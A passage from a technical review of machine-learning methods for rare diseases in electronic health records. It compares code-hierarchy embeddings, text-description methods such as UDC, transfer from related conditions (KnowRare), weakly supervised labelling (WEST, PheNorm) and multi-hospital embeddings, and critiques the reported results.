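*SMI* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method that needs no training. A language model called BioBERT turns the names of a code and each broader category above it into embeddings, and SMI adds up the embeddings from all five levels.

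The researchers tested whether a code's embedding was closer to its true parent's than to those of unrelated codes. BioBERT on its own did worse on less frequent codes, while SMI's accuracy stayed high at every frequency. However, this test favours SMI because its embedding for a code already includes the parent's name.

A more useful test was to recommend drugs in MIMIC-IV, including 98 that occurred only 10 to 20 times. The score was the share of the correct rare drugs that appeared in the top 15 recommendations.

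| Method | Rare drugs found |
|---|---|
| SMI, with weights for each level | 44.2% |
| SMI, with equal weights | 41.4% |
| G-BERT | 40.7% |
| BioBERT, without the hierarchy | 37.6% |
| GRAM | 34.5% |

The comparison with BioBERT is the fairest test of the hierarchy, because SMI uses the same language model. It suggests that the hierarchy adds about four to seven percentage points. But drugs in the same chemical subgroup often share patients, more so than diseases in the same category, so the gain may not carry over to rare diseases. *HCOE* (2026), a related method, was also tested on rare drugs.

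The clearest breakdown of results by frequency comes from software that assigns ICD codes to medical text, a different task from predicting a diagnosis. *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026) replaces ordinary codes with "semantic IDs", sequences designed so that related codes share their first elements. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on MIMIC-IV.

| Occurrences in the training data | Number of codes | Ordinary codes | Semantic IDs | Gain |
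|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 | 444 | 60.8 | 63.2 | 2.5 |
| 101–500 | 887 | 37.7 | 41.7 | 4.1 |
| 51–100 | 760 | 25.3 | 29.1 | 3.8 |
| 11–50 | 2,711 | 16.0 | 19.0 | 3.0 |
| 1–10 | 11,279 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 0.6 |

Codes of medium frequency gained the most. The rarest group, which contains 70% of the codes, gained the least in absolute terms, and performance on it remained close to zero. GRAM's results on MIMIC-III were similar, with a much larger gain in the second-rarest fifth than in the rarest. This may be because a model can learn the general features of a disease from related codes but still needs some patients with the disease to learn what distinguishes it.

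Other recent work does not separate rare codes from common ones. Thukral, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models*, added ICD-10 categories to two kinds of Transformer and predicted readmission and emergency admission in MIMIC-IV. The hierarchy significantly improved AUROC in 26 of 28 comparisons, but the gains were small. For readmission, the best scores rose from 0.681 to 0.692 in one model and from 0.699 to 0.711 in the other. *HypEHR* (2026) includes the hierarchy in its training objective but reports that this was not the main source of its performance.

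### When related codes mislead

Diseases in the same category, such as E75 in ICD-10, can differ greatly. Fabry disease damages the kidneys, heart and nerves, Gaucher disease often enlarges the liver and spleen, and the usual form of Tay-Sachs disease destroys nerve cells in infancy. The enzyme infusions that treat Fabry disease do not treat Gaucher disease. If a model recommends drugs for Fabry patients mainly from what it has learned about E75 as a whole, it may recommend the wrong enzyme.

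Song and colleagues' mathematical analysis points to the same problem. Under their assumptions, as a code becomes very rare, its SMI embedding can still be told apart from every other code's except its parent's. Two very rare diseases with the same parent would therefore both resemble the parent, and so each other.

The parent category may also have too few patients to help. Most of the diseases in E75 are rare, so a model may have to rely on the next level up, the block of metabolic disorders. In hospital records, high cholesterol, dehydration and abnormal salt levels dominate that block, and a model can learn almost nothing about Fabry disease from them.

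ICD also groups some diseases by organ and others by cause. Fabry disease is in the chapter on endocrine, nutritional and metabolic diseases, while the codes for kidney failure and heart disease are in other chapters. An embedding based only on the hierarchy would place Fabry disease far from the complications that might lead a doctor to suspect it. KEEP can learn the links between a disease and its complications from how often their codes occur together, but these counts are small for a rare disease.

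A hierarchy can put closely related conditions in separate groups. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating medical code descriptions for diagnosis prediction in healthcare*, give the example of two ICD-9 codes for heart failure, 428.32 and 398.91, which are in separate groups because the second is for heart failure caused by rheumatic disease. They argue that GRAM's performance depends heavily on the choice of hierarchy. But Choi and colleagues got similar results with the ICD-9 hierarchy and the one they used for their main tests, so the choice may matter less than Ma and colleagues suggest, at least between two fairly similar hierarchies.

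Adding a hierarchy may also make distant diseases look more alike. In one of Thukral and colleagues' models, it raised the average cosine similarity of codes with the same first two characters from 0.286 to 0.357. For codes in the same chapter with different first two characters, similarity rose from 0.267 to 0.344, a slightly larger increase. They regard both increases as an improvement, but a chapter can contain hundreds of diseases with little in common, and representing these as more alike may make them harder to tell apart.

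One remedy is to add other kinds of links. *Unified Clinical Vocabulary Embeddings for Advancing Precision Medicine* (Johnson, Gottlieb and colleagues) combined seven medical vocabularies into a network of 67,124 codes and 1.3 million links, many of them based on the medical literature. The embeddings still grouped diseases broadly by organ, but diabetic eye disease was near other eye conditions instead of with most other endocrine diseases. Links based on the literature help only with diseases that it describes well enough.

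Disease hierarchies cannot help much with a rare disease that has no code of its own. Hospitals often record such a disease under an "other specified" code, which may cover many conditions grouped only because they fit no other code. The parent category describes what is typical of the other diseases in it, so it adds little information about the rare one.

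## Adding text descriptions of diseases

A written description can distinguish diseases that a hierarchy groups together. Fabry disease and Gaucher disease are both in category E75, but descriptions of them mention different organs. A disease with only ten patients in a dataset can also have as full an entry in a medical reference work as high blood pressure, and a program can turn that entry into an embedding without any patient data. But many methods use only the code's official title, which may be three or four words long.

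### Early use of code titles

In 2019, Ma and colleagues tried this with much simpler tools than today's language models. They took the title of each ICD-9 code from a website and replaced each word with a pretrained embedding of 300 numbers. A small network then scanned every run of two, three and four words, with 100 pattern detectors for each length. The strongest response from each detector became one of the 300 numbers in the code's embedding. Two heart failure codes that ICD-9 places in separate groups could get similar embeddings because their titles share the words "heart failure".

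The researchers added these embeddings to six existing models to predict the diagnosis categories at the next visit. The table gives the share of true categories among the top 20 guesses for three of the models, on MIMIC-III and on insurance claims from patients with heart failure.

| Model | MIMIC-III, without titles | MIMIC-III, with titles | Claims, without titles | Claims, with titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
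| Latest visit only | 71.1% | 72.4% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| Recurrent network | 68.9% | 72.0% | 81.3% | 83.6% |
| GRAM (recurrent network with hierarchy) | 71.3% | 72.0% | 85.4% | 85.8% |

On MIMIC-III, the hierarchy made no difference once the recurrent network had the titles. On the claims data, the hierarchy helped more than the titles did, and the titles added little to it. Text and hierarchy seem to supply much of the same information. Part of the gain from titles may also come from larger embeddings, since those made from titles had 300 dimensions and those of the original models had 180 or 150.

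Two of the six original models got no predictions right in the rarest quarter of the MIMIC-III categories, but both got some right with titles added. In the most common quarter, all the models did about equally well. This is encouraging, but there were only 171 categories, so even a rare one could cover many diseases.

### How UDC translates text into co-occurrence

UDC, Zhao and Zhang's method in *Unveiling Discrete Clues*, uses text less directly. It works in three stages to estimate, from a rare disease's description, what co-occurrence embedding the disease would have had if it had been common.

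The first stage produces two embeddings for every disease. One comes from an ordinary Transformer trained on the records of all patients, so it reflects which codes appear together and is unreliable for rare ones. The other is computed by SapBERT from the code's text description. SapBERT is a language model trained to give similar embeddings to different names for the same medical concept.

The second stage learns to translate between the two. A small network for each type of embedding first converts it to a common format. UDC then approximates the result using four codebooks, each a list of 64 learned embeddings. This is residual quantization: the program picks the closest entry in the first codebook, subtracts it, and looks for the closest match to the remainder in the next codebook. If r₀ is the converted embedding and cₗ the entry chosen from codebook l, then

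rₗ = rₗ₋₁ − cₗ.

Here is an invented example with embeddings of two numbers and two codebooks of two entries each.

| Step | Left to match | First entry | Second entry | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.9, 0.4] | [1.0, 0.0] | [0.0, 1.0] | First |
| 2 | [−0.1, 0.4] | [0.3, −0.2] | [0.0, 0.5] | Second |

The approximation is the sum of the chosen entries, [1.0, 0.5]. It is 0.41 away from the original after the first step and 0.14 away after the second.

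Four codebooks of 64 entries each give about 17 million possible combinations, but UDC has to learn only 256 entries. A rare disease can therefore get its own combination of entries that UDC learned from other diseases. Zhao and Zhang compare the entries to symptoms, which helps in picturing the method, but training doesn't tie any entry to a particular symptom.

Text embeddings and co-occurrence embeddings share the same codebooks. Two further networks decode a sum of codebook entries, one into a text embedding and the other into a co-occurrence embedding. If a disease's description and its co-occurrence embedding lead to the same four entries, UDC can convert the description into a co-occurrence embedding. UDC learns this conversion only from common diseases, because only their co-occurrence embeddings are good enough to imitate. In the MIMIC-III diagnosis task, it probably learns from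 about 800 codes.

In the third stage, UDC replaces the embeddings of the other 3,200 or so codes with translations of their descriptions. Common diseases keep embeddings based on co-occurrence, although these also pass through the codebooks. UDC then freezes the embeddings and retrains the Transformer so that it can adapt to them. Results were worse when Zhao and Zhang skipped this retraining. Training everything at once failed because the model learned co-occurrence first and the translation collapsed.

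### What the three additions contribute

Zhao and Zhang made three changes to standard residual quantization. The first is meant for diseases with nearly identical descriptions. Their example is type 1 and type 2 diabetes, which may both appear as "diabetes without complications" although type 1 usually requires lifelong insulin. UDC summarises the procedures and drugs from the same visit in a list of numbers, f, and uses it to adjust the sum of entries, z:

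z_new = a(z) × (f − mean of f) / (standard deviation of f) + b(z),

where a and b are learned. The same disease can therefore have a different embedding at each visit.

The second change is a contrastive loss, which trains the model to make z similar to the embeddings of the diagnoses or drugs that come next and dissimilar to those of wrong answers. UDC makes some wrong answers deliberately difficult, either by swapping some of the correct diagnoses or drugs for random ones or by comparing a co-occurrence embedding with text embeddings of the wrong targets.

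The third change, mutual teaching, pushes the text and co-occurrence representations of a disease towards the same codebook entries. Each entry moves towards both representations of the diseases assigned to it. The network that converts text is also penalised for differing from the entries chosen for co-occurrence, and vice versa. Without this, the two representations of a disease could be assigned different entries, and the translation would be wrong.

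The table shows the results on MIMIC-III when the researchers removed each change. Pres@20 measures precision among the top 20 diagnoses, and Jaccard measures the overlap between recommended and actual drugs.

| Version | Diagnosis (Pres@20) | Drugs (Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|
| Full UDC | 0.371 | 0.526 |
| Without visit context | 0.361 | 0.518 |
| Without contrastive loss | 0.360 | 0.518 |
| Without mutual teaching | 0.359 | 0.517 |
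| Best earlier method | 0.359 | 0.517 |
| Plain Transformer | 0.314 | 0.501 |

Removing any one of the three eliminates most or all of UDC's lead over the best earlier method. But in diagnosis, each reduced version keeps about 80% of UDC's improvement over the plain Transformer.

None of the reduced versions removes the text, so the experiment can't show how much of that remaining improvement comes from the descriptions. Some of it could come from the second round of training or from the visit context. A useful comparison would give the Transformer the SapBERT embeddings directly and retrain it in the same way. UDC did better when Zhao and Zhang replaced SapBERT with BioGPT, a larger language model trained on more medical text, which is indirect evidence that the text matters.

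### UDC's overall results

UDC had the best score on every measure in diagnosis prediction. These are the Acc@20 results.

| Method | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV | eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.2841 | 0.3047 | 0.6431 |
| GRAM | 0.3190 | 0.3024 | 0.6452 |
| RAREMed | 0.3208 | 0.3153 | 0.6572 |
| SeqCare | 0.3245 | 0.3233 | 0.6639 |
| UDC | 0.3377 | 0.3324 | 0.6724 |

SeqCare, the strongest competitor, draws on an external network of medical facts and tries to filter out the irrelevant ones. UDC outperforms it by 0.013 on MIMIC-III and about 0.009 on the other two datasets. These gains are small, and the paper reports them without uncertainty ranges. GRAM's hierarchy alone achieves about two thirds of UDC's improvement over the Transformer on MIMIC-III, but none of it on MIMIC-IV.

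UDC's Jaccard score for recommending drugs was 0.526 on MIMIC-III, compared with 0.517 for the runner-up, GraphCare. On MIMIC-IV, the two methods had nearly the same AUPRC (0.7580 and 0.7576). Zhao and Zhang also show the recommendations for one randomly chosen patient who received 12 kinds of drug. UDC and RAREMed found the same nine and missed the same three, and UDC scored higher only because it made one wrong recommendation instead of three.

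The gains were largest in the four less frequent groups of codes. These codes are uncommon in hospital datasets, but none of the results is for a named rare disease.

### RAREMed: more training on the same records

RAREMed aims to help similar patients without any outside text. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Leave No Patient Behind*, designed it for recommending drugs. It puts a patient's diagnoses and procedures into one sequence, in order of importance, and a Transformer condenses the sequence into a single patient embedding. Before it learns about drugs, the model trains on two other tasks:

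- **Sequence matching:** the model sees a list of diagnoses and a list of procedures and has to tell whether they belong to the same patient. For the false pairs, the researchers swap in a list from someone else.
- **Self-reconstruction:** the model has to recover every diagnosis and procedure in the sequence from the patient embedding alone, so it is penalised for losing the rare ones.

Both tasks get more training out of each patient with a rare disease, but they don't add patients or medical knowledge.

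In the researchers' own test on MIMIC-IV, this pretraining raised the Jaccard score from 0.441 to 0.452 for the fifth of patients with the rarest codes and from 0.472 to 0.477 for the fifth with the most common codes. It also worked better than resampling patients to favour those with rare codes, which fits the weak results for rebalancing described earlier.

Zhao and Zhang found that RAREMed lost accuracy on common diseases, but this does not contradict the gain its developers found for patients with common codes. Zhao and Zhang compared RAREMed with other methods on diagnosis prediction, a task it was not designed for, while its developers compared it with a version without pretraining.

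Both papers group patients by their rarest code for drug recommendations. Patients with many diagnoses are more likely to have at least one rare code. In MIMIC-IV, patients with rarer codes also had more procedures and took more drugs, including less common ones. Lower scores in the rarest group may therefore partly reflect how ill these patients are, rather than a poor embedding of the rare disease.

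### Does the translation hold for rare diseases?

UDC assumes that the link between description and co-occurrence is the same for rare diseases as for common ones. Zhao and Zhang did not test this directly. They could have hidden the co-occurrence embeddings of some common diseases, estimated them from the text, and compared the estimates with the originals. A close match would support the assumption, but rare diseases could still follow a different pattern.

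Fabry disease shows how the assumption could fail. MIMIC-III uses ICD-9, which files the disease under 272.7, "Lipidoses". The common codes with the most similar titles are for high cholesterol and other raised blood fats. A translation learned from common diseases could therefore give Fabry disease an embedding similar to theirs, even though its complications include kidney failure in early middle age. A longer description that mentioned the kidneys and nerves would reduce this risk.

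The SMI study by Song and colleagues has some evidence for and against this approach. In favour, it found that text embeddings represent some qualifiers consistently. The study measured how the embedding changes from a broad ICD-9 code to a more specific one. These changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.66 when two specific codes added the same qualifier, such as a type of complication, and 0.08 when the qualifiers differed. If UDC learns what a qualifier implies from common diseases, it may be able to apply that knowledge to rare ones.

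But language models are also worse at representing specific diseases than broad categories. In the parent-matching test described earlier, BioBERT's accuracy fell from 85.1% at the broadest level of the hierarchy to 58.6% at the most specific. Song and colleagues say this is because specific terms are rarer. Length and wording may also matter, because the titles of very specific codes often differ by only a word or two. A disease that is rare in hospital records can still be well covered in the medical literature, because many rare diseases have been studied for decades.

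SapBERT, the language model in UDC, did much better than BioBERT at recognising related diagnoses, with an F1 of 67 compared with about 43. It was no better at matching diagnoses to their drugs, where both models scored 52.9. (One of the paper's tables gives BioBERT 50.9, but the F1 calculated from its precision and recall is 52.9.) Recognising diseases with similar names evidently helps little in predicting how doctors treat them, and a useful co-occurrence embedding has to capture both kinds of relationship.

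The visit context only partly solves the problem of similar descriptions. Under UDC's formula, two diseases with the same four entries get the same embedding whenever the procedures and drugs also match. A patient with type 2 diabetes who needs insulin could then look like one with type 1. UDC's drug categories are also broad. The enzyme infusions for Fabry disease and Gaucher disease are both in category A16A, so the two diseases could not be distinguished by context.

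### When there is little text to use

Some codes have no usable description. *Rethinking Tokenization for Clinical Time Series* (2025), a study of how to feed records into models, found that 75% of the descriptions were missing from a standard mapping. A language model can do little with bare identifiers such as "INFUSION_END//225166". The study replaced them with readable text, in this case "Infusion of potassium chloride ended".

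A language model can also write the descriptions. *Enhancing Rare Codes via Probability-Biased Directed Graph Attention for Long-Tail ICD Coding* (2025), which is about assigning codes to medical notes, uses GPT-4o to describe each code's clinical context, related procedures and accompanying diseases. These descriptions provide far more information than a code's title, but the language model may make more mistakes about obscure diseases, and developers are less likely to notice them.

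Neither approach helps with the rare diseases that hospitals record under an "other specified" code, because a description of that code can't show which disease the patient has.

### Newer methods

*Multimodal Medical Code Tokenizer* (2025) presents MedTok, which also represents codes using a shared codebook. It covers 617,490 codes from eight vocabularies and combines each code's text description with its links in a network of biomedical facts. Part of the codebook is for the text, part for the links and part for what they have in common. Adding MedTok to five existing models raised AUPRC by an average of 0.033 on MIMIC-III and 0.027 on MIMIC-IV. In a separate dataset, it raised the AUPRC for new diagnoses of pancreatic cancer from 0.053 to 0.082 in one model but made no difference in another. These figures are averages over whole tasks and don't measure performance on rare codes separately.

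Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction*, add codebook entries to a language model's vocabulary as new words. Their system, CARing, turns each disease's name and position in the ICD hierarchy into three entries. The model learns how to use them from patient records and from text written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table gives results on MIMIC-III. Recall is the share of the next visit's diagnoses that appear in the top 30 predictions, and weighted F1 is an average over diagnoses that normally gives more weight to frequent ones.

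| Method | Recall in top 30 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RETAIN (records only) | 40.1% | 21.3% |
| HieraMed (descriptions written by a language model) | 41.2% | 21.8% |
| BoxLM (language model and hierarchy) | 41.8% | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with no training on these records | 42.6% | 30.8% |
| CARing | 46.0% | 27.6% |

DeepSeek beat every earlier method in the comparison on both measures, despite having no training on the task. General medical knowledge from text evidently helps a lot in predicting diagnoses, at least the frequent ones.

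Most of CARing's lead came from how the model was trained, not from better descriptions. In an early version, adding the ICD hierarchy to the disease names raised recall only from 39.0% to 39.7%. Changing the reward helped much more. CARing makes 16 attempts per patient, each naming one diagnosis. With a standard reward for each correct answer, the attempts converged on a few diagnoses and recall fell from 39.5% to 34.7%. Zhang and colleagues therefore divided the reward for a diagnosis by the number of attempts that named it. If eight attempts correctly name high blood pressure and one correctly names Fabry disease, each of the eight earns 1/8 and the ninth earns 1. Recall rose to 40.3%, and to 46.0% when the model also trained directly on correct diagnoses that its attempts might have missed.

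This reward should favour rare diagnoses, but Zhang and colleagues do not report results by frequency. Their most relevant test used 10,000 MIMIC-IV patients, and many of the diagnoses to be predicted never appeared in the training records. CARing's weighted F1 was 1.0 point lower than on MIMIC-III, while the scores of the seven earlier methods trained on records were 1.4 to 8.0 points lower. This suggests that text helps with unfamiliar codes, although the two datasets differ in other ways. Neither this comparison nor the one by Song and colleagues included UDC, so the evidence for it still comes from its developers.

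## Learning from other diseases, hospitals and uncertain labels

A model can learn what Fabry disease is from a written description, but it needs data on what happened to real patients to predict which Fabry patients in intensive care are likely to die. If a hospital has only ten patients with the disease, the rest of the training data has to come from patients with other diseases, patients with unconfirmed diagnoses, or patients at other hospitals.

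### Borrowing patients with other diseases

Meta-learning was an early way to do this. MetaPred, a method from 2019, looks for starting parameters that a model can adapt to a new disease using very few patients. In the general form of the technique, the model takes a small step that reduces its loss L on patients with one source disease:

θ′ = θ − α × ∇L(θ).

Here θ stands for the starting parameters, ∇L(θ) for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α for the size of the step. Training then changes θ so that the adapted parameters, θ′, predict well for patients whose data were not used in the step. After repeating this for many common diseases, developers take the same kind of step using data from the few patients with the rare disease.

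KnowRare, the method in *Bridging Data Gaps of Rare Conditions in ICU*, adds a way to choose which diseases to learn from. It predicts outcomes such as death or readmission for intensive-care patients who already have a primary diagnosis, rather than diagnosing rare conditions. Its inputs are the patients' age, gender, race, vital signs and laboratory tests.

KnowRare first pretrains a recurrent network on all patients, whatever their condition. It divides 48 hours of measurements from each MIMIC-III patient, or 24 hours from each eICU patient, into 24 intervals, and trains the network to predict the measurements in each interval from those in earlier ones. The network needs no outcome labels for this, and it learns how heart rate, blood pressure and blood test results usually change over time.

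Next, KnowRare looks for conditions that resemble the rare one. It compares every pair of conditions in three ways:

- **Diagnoses:** how often the two conditions appear in the same record, as a share of all the first condition's co-occurrences.
- **Measurements:** 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between the two conditions' average measurements and the spread of those measurements.
- **Drugs:** the Jaccard score for the drugs that patients with each condition receive.

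A program condenses these links into one embedding per condition. KnowRare then selects the 10% of conditions whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the rare condition's, which gives 27 source conditions for each rare condition in MIMIC-III.

In the last step, the pretrained network learns to predict the outcome from patients with the rare condition and the selected ones, with more weight on those with less common conditions. A second network, the discriminator, receives the patient's embedding and predicted outcome and learns to guess which condition the patient has. The main network's training rewards it for predicting the outcome correctly and for making the discriminator guess wrong:

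total loss = outcome loss − λ × discriminator loss.

The plus sign in the published formula is probably a misprint, because it would reward the main network for helping the discriminator. If the discriminator cannot tell the conditions apart, the embedding describes patients by features that the conditions share, and what the model learns from the 27 source conditions is more likely to apply to the rare one. But the network may also discard differences that matter. For example, a low platelet count may be a warning sign after an injury, but it is part of aplastic anemia, a disease in which the bone marrow makes too few blood cells.

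### What KnowRare gained

The table gives AUPRC for KnowRare, for the best of the other methods on each task, and for a plain recurrent network of the same type (an LSTM).

| Task | KnowRare | Best other method | LSTM, all conditions | LSTM, rare conditions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 90 days (MIMIC-III) | 0.744 | 0.737 | 0.725 | 0.339 |
| Readmission within 30 days (MIMIC-III) | 0.716 | 0.711 | 0.693 | 0.370 |
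| Death in intensive care (eICU) | 0.709 | 0.636 | 0.569 | 0.427 |
| Remaining length of stay (eICU) | 0.206 | 0.176 | 0.124 | 0.125 |
| Presence of 25 acute conditions (eICU) | 0.244 | 0.237 | 0.137 | 0.131 |

Learning from other conditions clearly helped to predict death and readmission. Most of the gain on the MIMIC-III tasks came from training on all patients, and KnowRare added only about 0.02. MetaPred came second on the last two tasks, but on the two MIMIC-III tasks it did much worse than the LSTM trained on all conditions.

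These scores come from very few patients. Of the conditions below KnowRare's threshold for rarity, the researchers tested only ten in each dataset, with 10 to 14 patients per condition. The ten in MIMIC-III have 111 patients in total, of whom 19 died within 90 days and 12 were readmitted within 30 days. About a sixth of the patients were in the test set, so it would have contained about three deaths and two readmissions. A model that ranked the two readmitted patients first and second would have an AUPRC of 1, but one that ranked them first and fourth would have an AUPRC of 0.75. A lead of 0.005 in predicting readmission is therefore meaningless, and the larger lead in predicting death in intensive care could also be luck.

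KnowRare predicted length of stay about as well as guessing (AUROC 0.509). For death in intensive care, APACHE IV, a standard severity score, had an AUPRC of 0.639, higher than that of every machine-learning method tested except KnowRare.

A test on septicaemia, a common and dangerous bloodstream infection, is more convincing because it did not depend on only a dozen patients. The researchers trained KnowRare on a tenth of the septicaemia cases and skipped the pretraining. On three of the five tasks, it matched or beat an LSTM trained on all the cases. On the other two, the LSTM needed at least three times as many cases as KnowRare to beat it.

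### When other diseases make predictions worse

Negative transfer occurs when training on a source disease worsens predictions for the target disease. The earlier example of enzyme infusions for Fabry and Gaucher disease was hypothetical, but the KnowRare experiments include real cases. When RETAIN, an older recurrent network, was trained on all conditions instead of only the rare ones, its AUPRC for the 25 acute conditions fell from 0.172 to 0.061. A Transformer's AUPRC for length of stay fell from 0.135 to 0.090.

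KnowRare's developers attribute this to differences between the 208 hospitals in eICU, since adding other conditions helped in MIMIC-III, which comes from one hospital. Those differences can only be part of the reason, because adding other conditions also helped all three standard networks predict death in intensive care, which is an eICU task. Signs that a patient is dying, such as falling blood pressure, are probably similar in many diseases, while length of stay may depend more on the particular disease and each hospital's practices.

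KnowRare did better when it learned from a selected tenth of the conditions than from all of them. Using every condition lowered its AUPRC from 0.709 to 0.573 for death in intensive care and from 0.206 to 0.065 for length of stay. In a separate test of different proportions, results for most tasks were best with 10% to 20% of conditions, and for length of stay with 1%.

The discriminator was less reliable. Without it, the AUPRC for readmission fell from 0.716 to 0.481, but the scores for death in intensive care and the 25 acute conditions rose slightly.

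It is also unclear whether the selected conditions are medically similar. In the two cases that the researchers examined closely, over 95% of them came from a different ICD-9 chapter than the rare condition. The researchers see this as a strength, because a hierarchy would have missed these links. But two codes, 404 (heart and kidney disease due to high blood pressure) and 862 (injuries to organs in the chest), were among the sources for six of the ten MIMIC-III conditions, including Hodgkin's disease, tongue cancer, hypothermia and neck wounds, which have no obvious connection. A condition with ten patients has an unreliable embedding, so which conditions are nearest to it may depend partly on chance.

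### Labels that the model revises

An expert often has to read a patient's record to confirm a diagnosis, so few patients have a label that researchers can trust. Many more have a weak label, an inexpensive but imperfect sign of the disease such as a billing code.

For RarePT, described earlier, Jordan and colleagues labelled a participant "unknown" instead of healthy if the record lacked the diagnosis in question but contained a related one that made that absence uncertain.

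WEST ("weakly supervised transformer") goes further by estimating the probability that each patient with an uncertain diagnosis has the disease. Greco, Yang and colleagues tested it at Boston Children's Hospital on pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs) and severe asthma, in *A Weakly Supervised Transformer to Support Rare Disease Diagnosis from Electronic Health* (2025 preprint; final version in *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). Pulmonary hypertension is rare in children, but severe asthma is probably too common to meet the EU definition of a rare disease.

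| | Pulmonary hypertension | Severe asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a trusted label | 531 | 248 |
| Patients with an uncertain label | 13,774 | 7,387 |

The trusted labels came from expert review or a disease registry. For the other patients, an existing program called KOMAP scored how likely each was to have the disease, without using expert labels. The researchers converted these scores to probabilities using the patients with trusted labels.

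WEST then trains a Transformer on both groups. Its input is the codes or terms in each record that are most similar to the target disease, and how often each occurs. The researchers repeat each patient with a trusted label several times so that the larger group does not outweigh them, using a different random stretch of the patient's history each time. After each round of training, the version of the model that does best on held-out patients with trusted labels calculates new probabilities for the patients with uncertain labels. These probabilities become their labels for the next round, while the trusted labels stay the same.

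With an uncertain label of 0.7, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.7, so a model that memorised every label would return them unchanged. Revising the labels works only because the model has to give similar predictions to patients with similar records. If a patient with a label of 0.7 has tests and drugs like those of children whom experts have cleared, the model may predict 0.4, and that becomes the new label. The same process can spread errors. If KOMAP overestimates the risk for all children who have had heart surgery, and few trusted labels contradict it, the model will learn the error and pass it on to the next round.

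The researchers compared methods for detecting pulmonary hypertension after setting each to find 85% of the true cases.

| Method | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pulmonary hypertension codes | 0.845 | 65% |
| KOMAP | 0.858 | 81% |
| XGBoost (ordinary supervised training) | 0.820 | 86% |
| WEST | 0.913 | 88% |

WEST did best on both measures, but the test included only 106 patients. Half of them were used to choose the best version of the model and the other half to test it, and then the halves were swapped. For a test of this size, the margin of error on an AUROC of 0.91 is roughly 0.05 or 0.06 in either direction, about as large as WEST's lead over KOMAP. The preprint also doesn't include a version of WEST that leaves the uncertain labels unchanged, so the benefit of revising them is unknown.

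For severe asthma, the preprint reports only that the model's embeddings separated patients into two groups, one with 15 times the other's hazard of an episode of low oxygen (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 83). According to NCATS's *WEST AI Algorithm May Help Speed Diagnosis of Rare Diseases* (2026), an announcement from the US National Institutes of Health, the published study found that WEST was also better than the other models at identifying severe asthma.

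Tianxi Cai, one of the researchers, expressed hope in the announcement that WEST will help primary care doctors who see unfamiliar symptoms, but the tests in the preprint did not cover that use. Every patient in the pulmonary hypertension group already had a code suggesting the disease, so some doctor had considered it. WEST separated the real cases from the doubtful ones. This is useful for assembling a research group or cleaning up training labels, but it is much easier than finding a child whom nobody suspects of having the disease.

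### Weak labels when cases are scarce

Hong, Nelson and Williamson (2026), in *Performance of weakly-supervised electronic health record-based phenotyping methods in rare-outcome settings*, tested three methods that use no trusted labels. They simulated the patients, so they knew who had the disease.

The simplest of the three, PheNorm, counts diagnosis codes and mentions of the disease in doctors' notes, and adjusts for how many notes a patient has. It assumes that the adjusted counts follow two overlapping bell curves, one for patients with the disease and one for everyone else. It estimates both curves from unlabelled data. If f₁ and f₀ are the heights of the two curves at a patient's value and r is the prevalence, the patient's probability of disease is

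r × f₁ / [r × f₁ + (1 − r) × f₀].

Suppose a patient's value is ten times as likely among people with the disease as among others. The probability of disease is then 87% at a prevalence of 40%, 34% at 5%, and 0.5% at the EU limit for a rare disease. The curve for patients with the disease also becomes harder to estimate as prevalence falls. The simulated training sets had 9,800 patients, of whom about 490 would have the disease at a prevalence of 5%, but only about five at the EU limit. With so few cases, the program could easily fit that curve to another group, such as patients who see doctors often.

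MAP, another method, averages results from bell curves with results from a model of the raw counts. SureLDA can model several diseases at once and uses other information in the record. The researchers tried several versions of each method and repeated every simulation 2,500 times. The table compares two of their settings. The easy one had simple data and a prevalence of 40%. The other, which they consider closest to real vaccine-safety research, had complex data and a prevalence of 5%. The weak labels were closely related to the disease in both.

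| Method | AUROC, easy | PPV, easy | AUROC, realistic | PPV, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PheNorm | 1.00 | 98% | 0.86–0.94 | 30–46% |
| MAP | 1.00 | 98% | 0.84 | 20–21% |
| SureLDA | 0.72–0.86 | 55–73% | 0.91–0.95 | 34–53% |

In the realistic setting, even the best version had an AUROC of 0.95, but nearly half of the patients it flagged were false positives. With simple data and weak labels that carried no information about the disease, all the methods did little better than chance, as expected.

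The predicted probabilities were worse than the rankings. Hong and colleagues measured the average squared difference between predicted and true probabilities, which ranged from 0.14 to 0.57 across the three methods in the realistic setting. Predicting 5% for every patient would have given at most 0.05. The probabilities from such methods therefore need rescaling before they are used to create training labels, as Greco and colleagues did with KOMAP.

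A prevalence of 5% is also 100 times the EU limit. If the best version kept the same sensitivity and false-positive rate at that limit, only about 1% of the patients it flagged would have the disease. Developers can avoid some of these false alarms by applying the method only to patients with a code that raises suspicion of the disease, among whom it is much more common. But this excludes patients whose doctors have never suspected it.

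Weak labels may also help researchers get trusted ones. A random sample of records would contain almost no patients with a rare disease, so Hong and colleagues tried choosing records by predicted probability. From 1,028 real visits for possible anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, they picked 80 with high probabilities, 80 with low ones and 40 in between. The notes in these samples mentioned anaphylaxis 4.8 to 6.6 times on average, compared with 3.1 times in a random sample, and more of the patients had received epinephrine, the standard emergency treatment. These results are encouraging, but no expert reviewed the selected records to check whether they contained more true cases.

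### Combining hospitals

Patients at another hospital can have the same disease, so their records are better training data than those of patients with a similar disease. But the other hospital may code records differently, and its patients may also differ.

Li, Li and colleagues, in *Multi-Source Graph Synthesis (MUGS) for Pediatric Knowledge Graphs from Electronic Health Records*, combined data on 250,000 patients at Boston Children's Hospital with data on 2.5 million patients, mostly adults, at Mass General Brigham, a nearby hospital system. The simplest approach is to add up the two co-occurrence tables and learn one embedding per code. MUGS instead splits the embedding of code i at hospital k into three parts:

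uᵢₖ = (part shared by related codes) + (part for code i) + (correction for hospital k).

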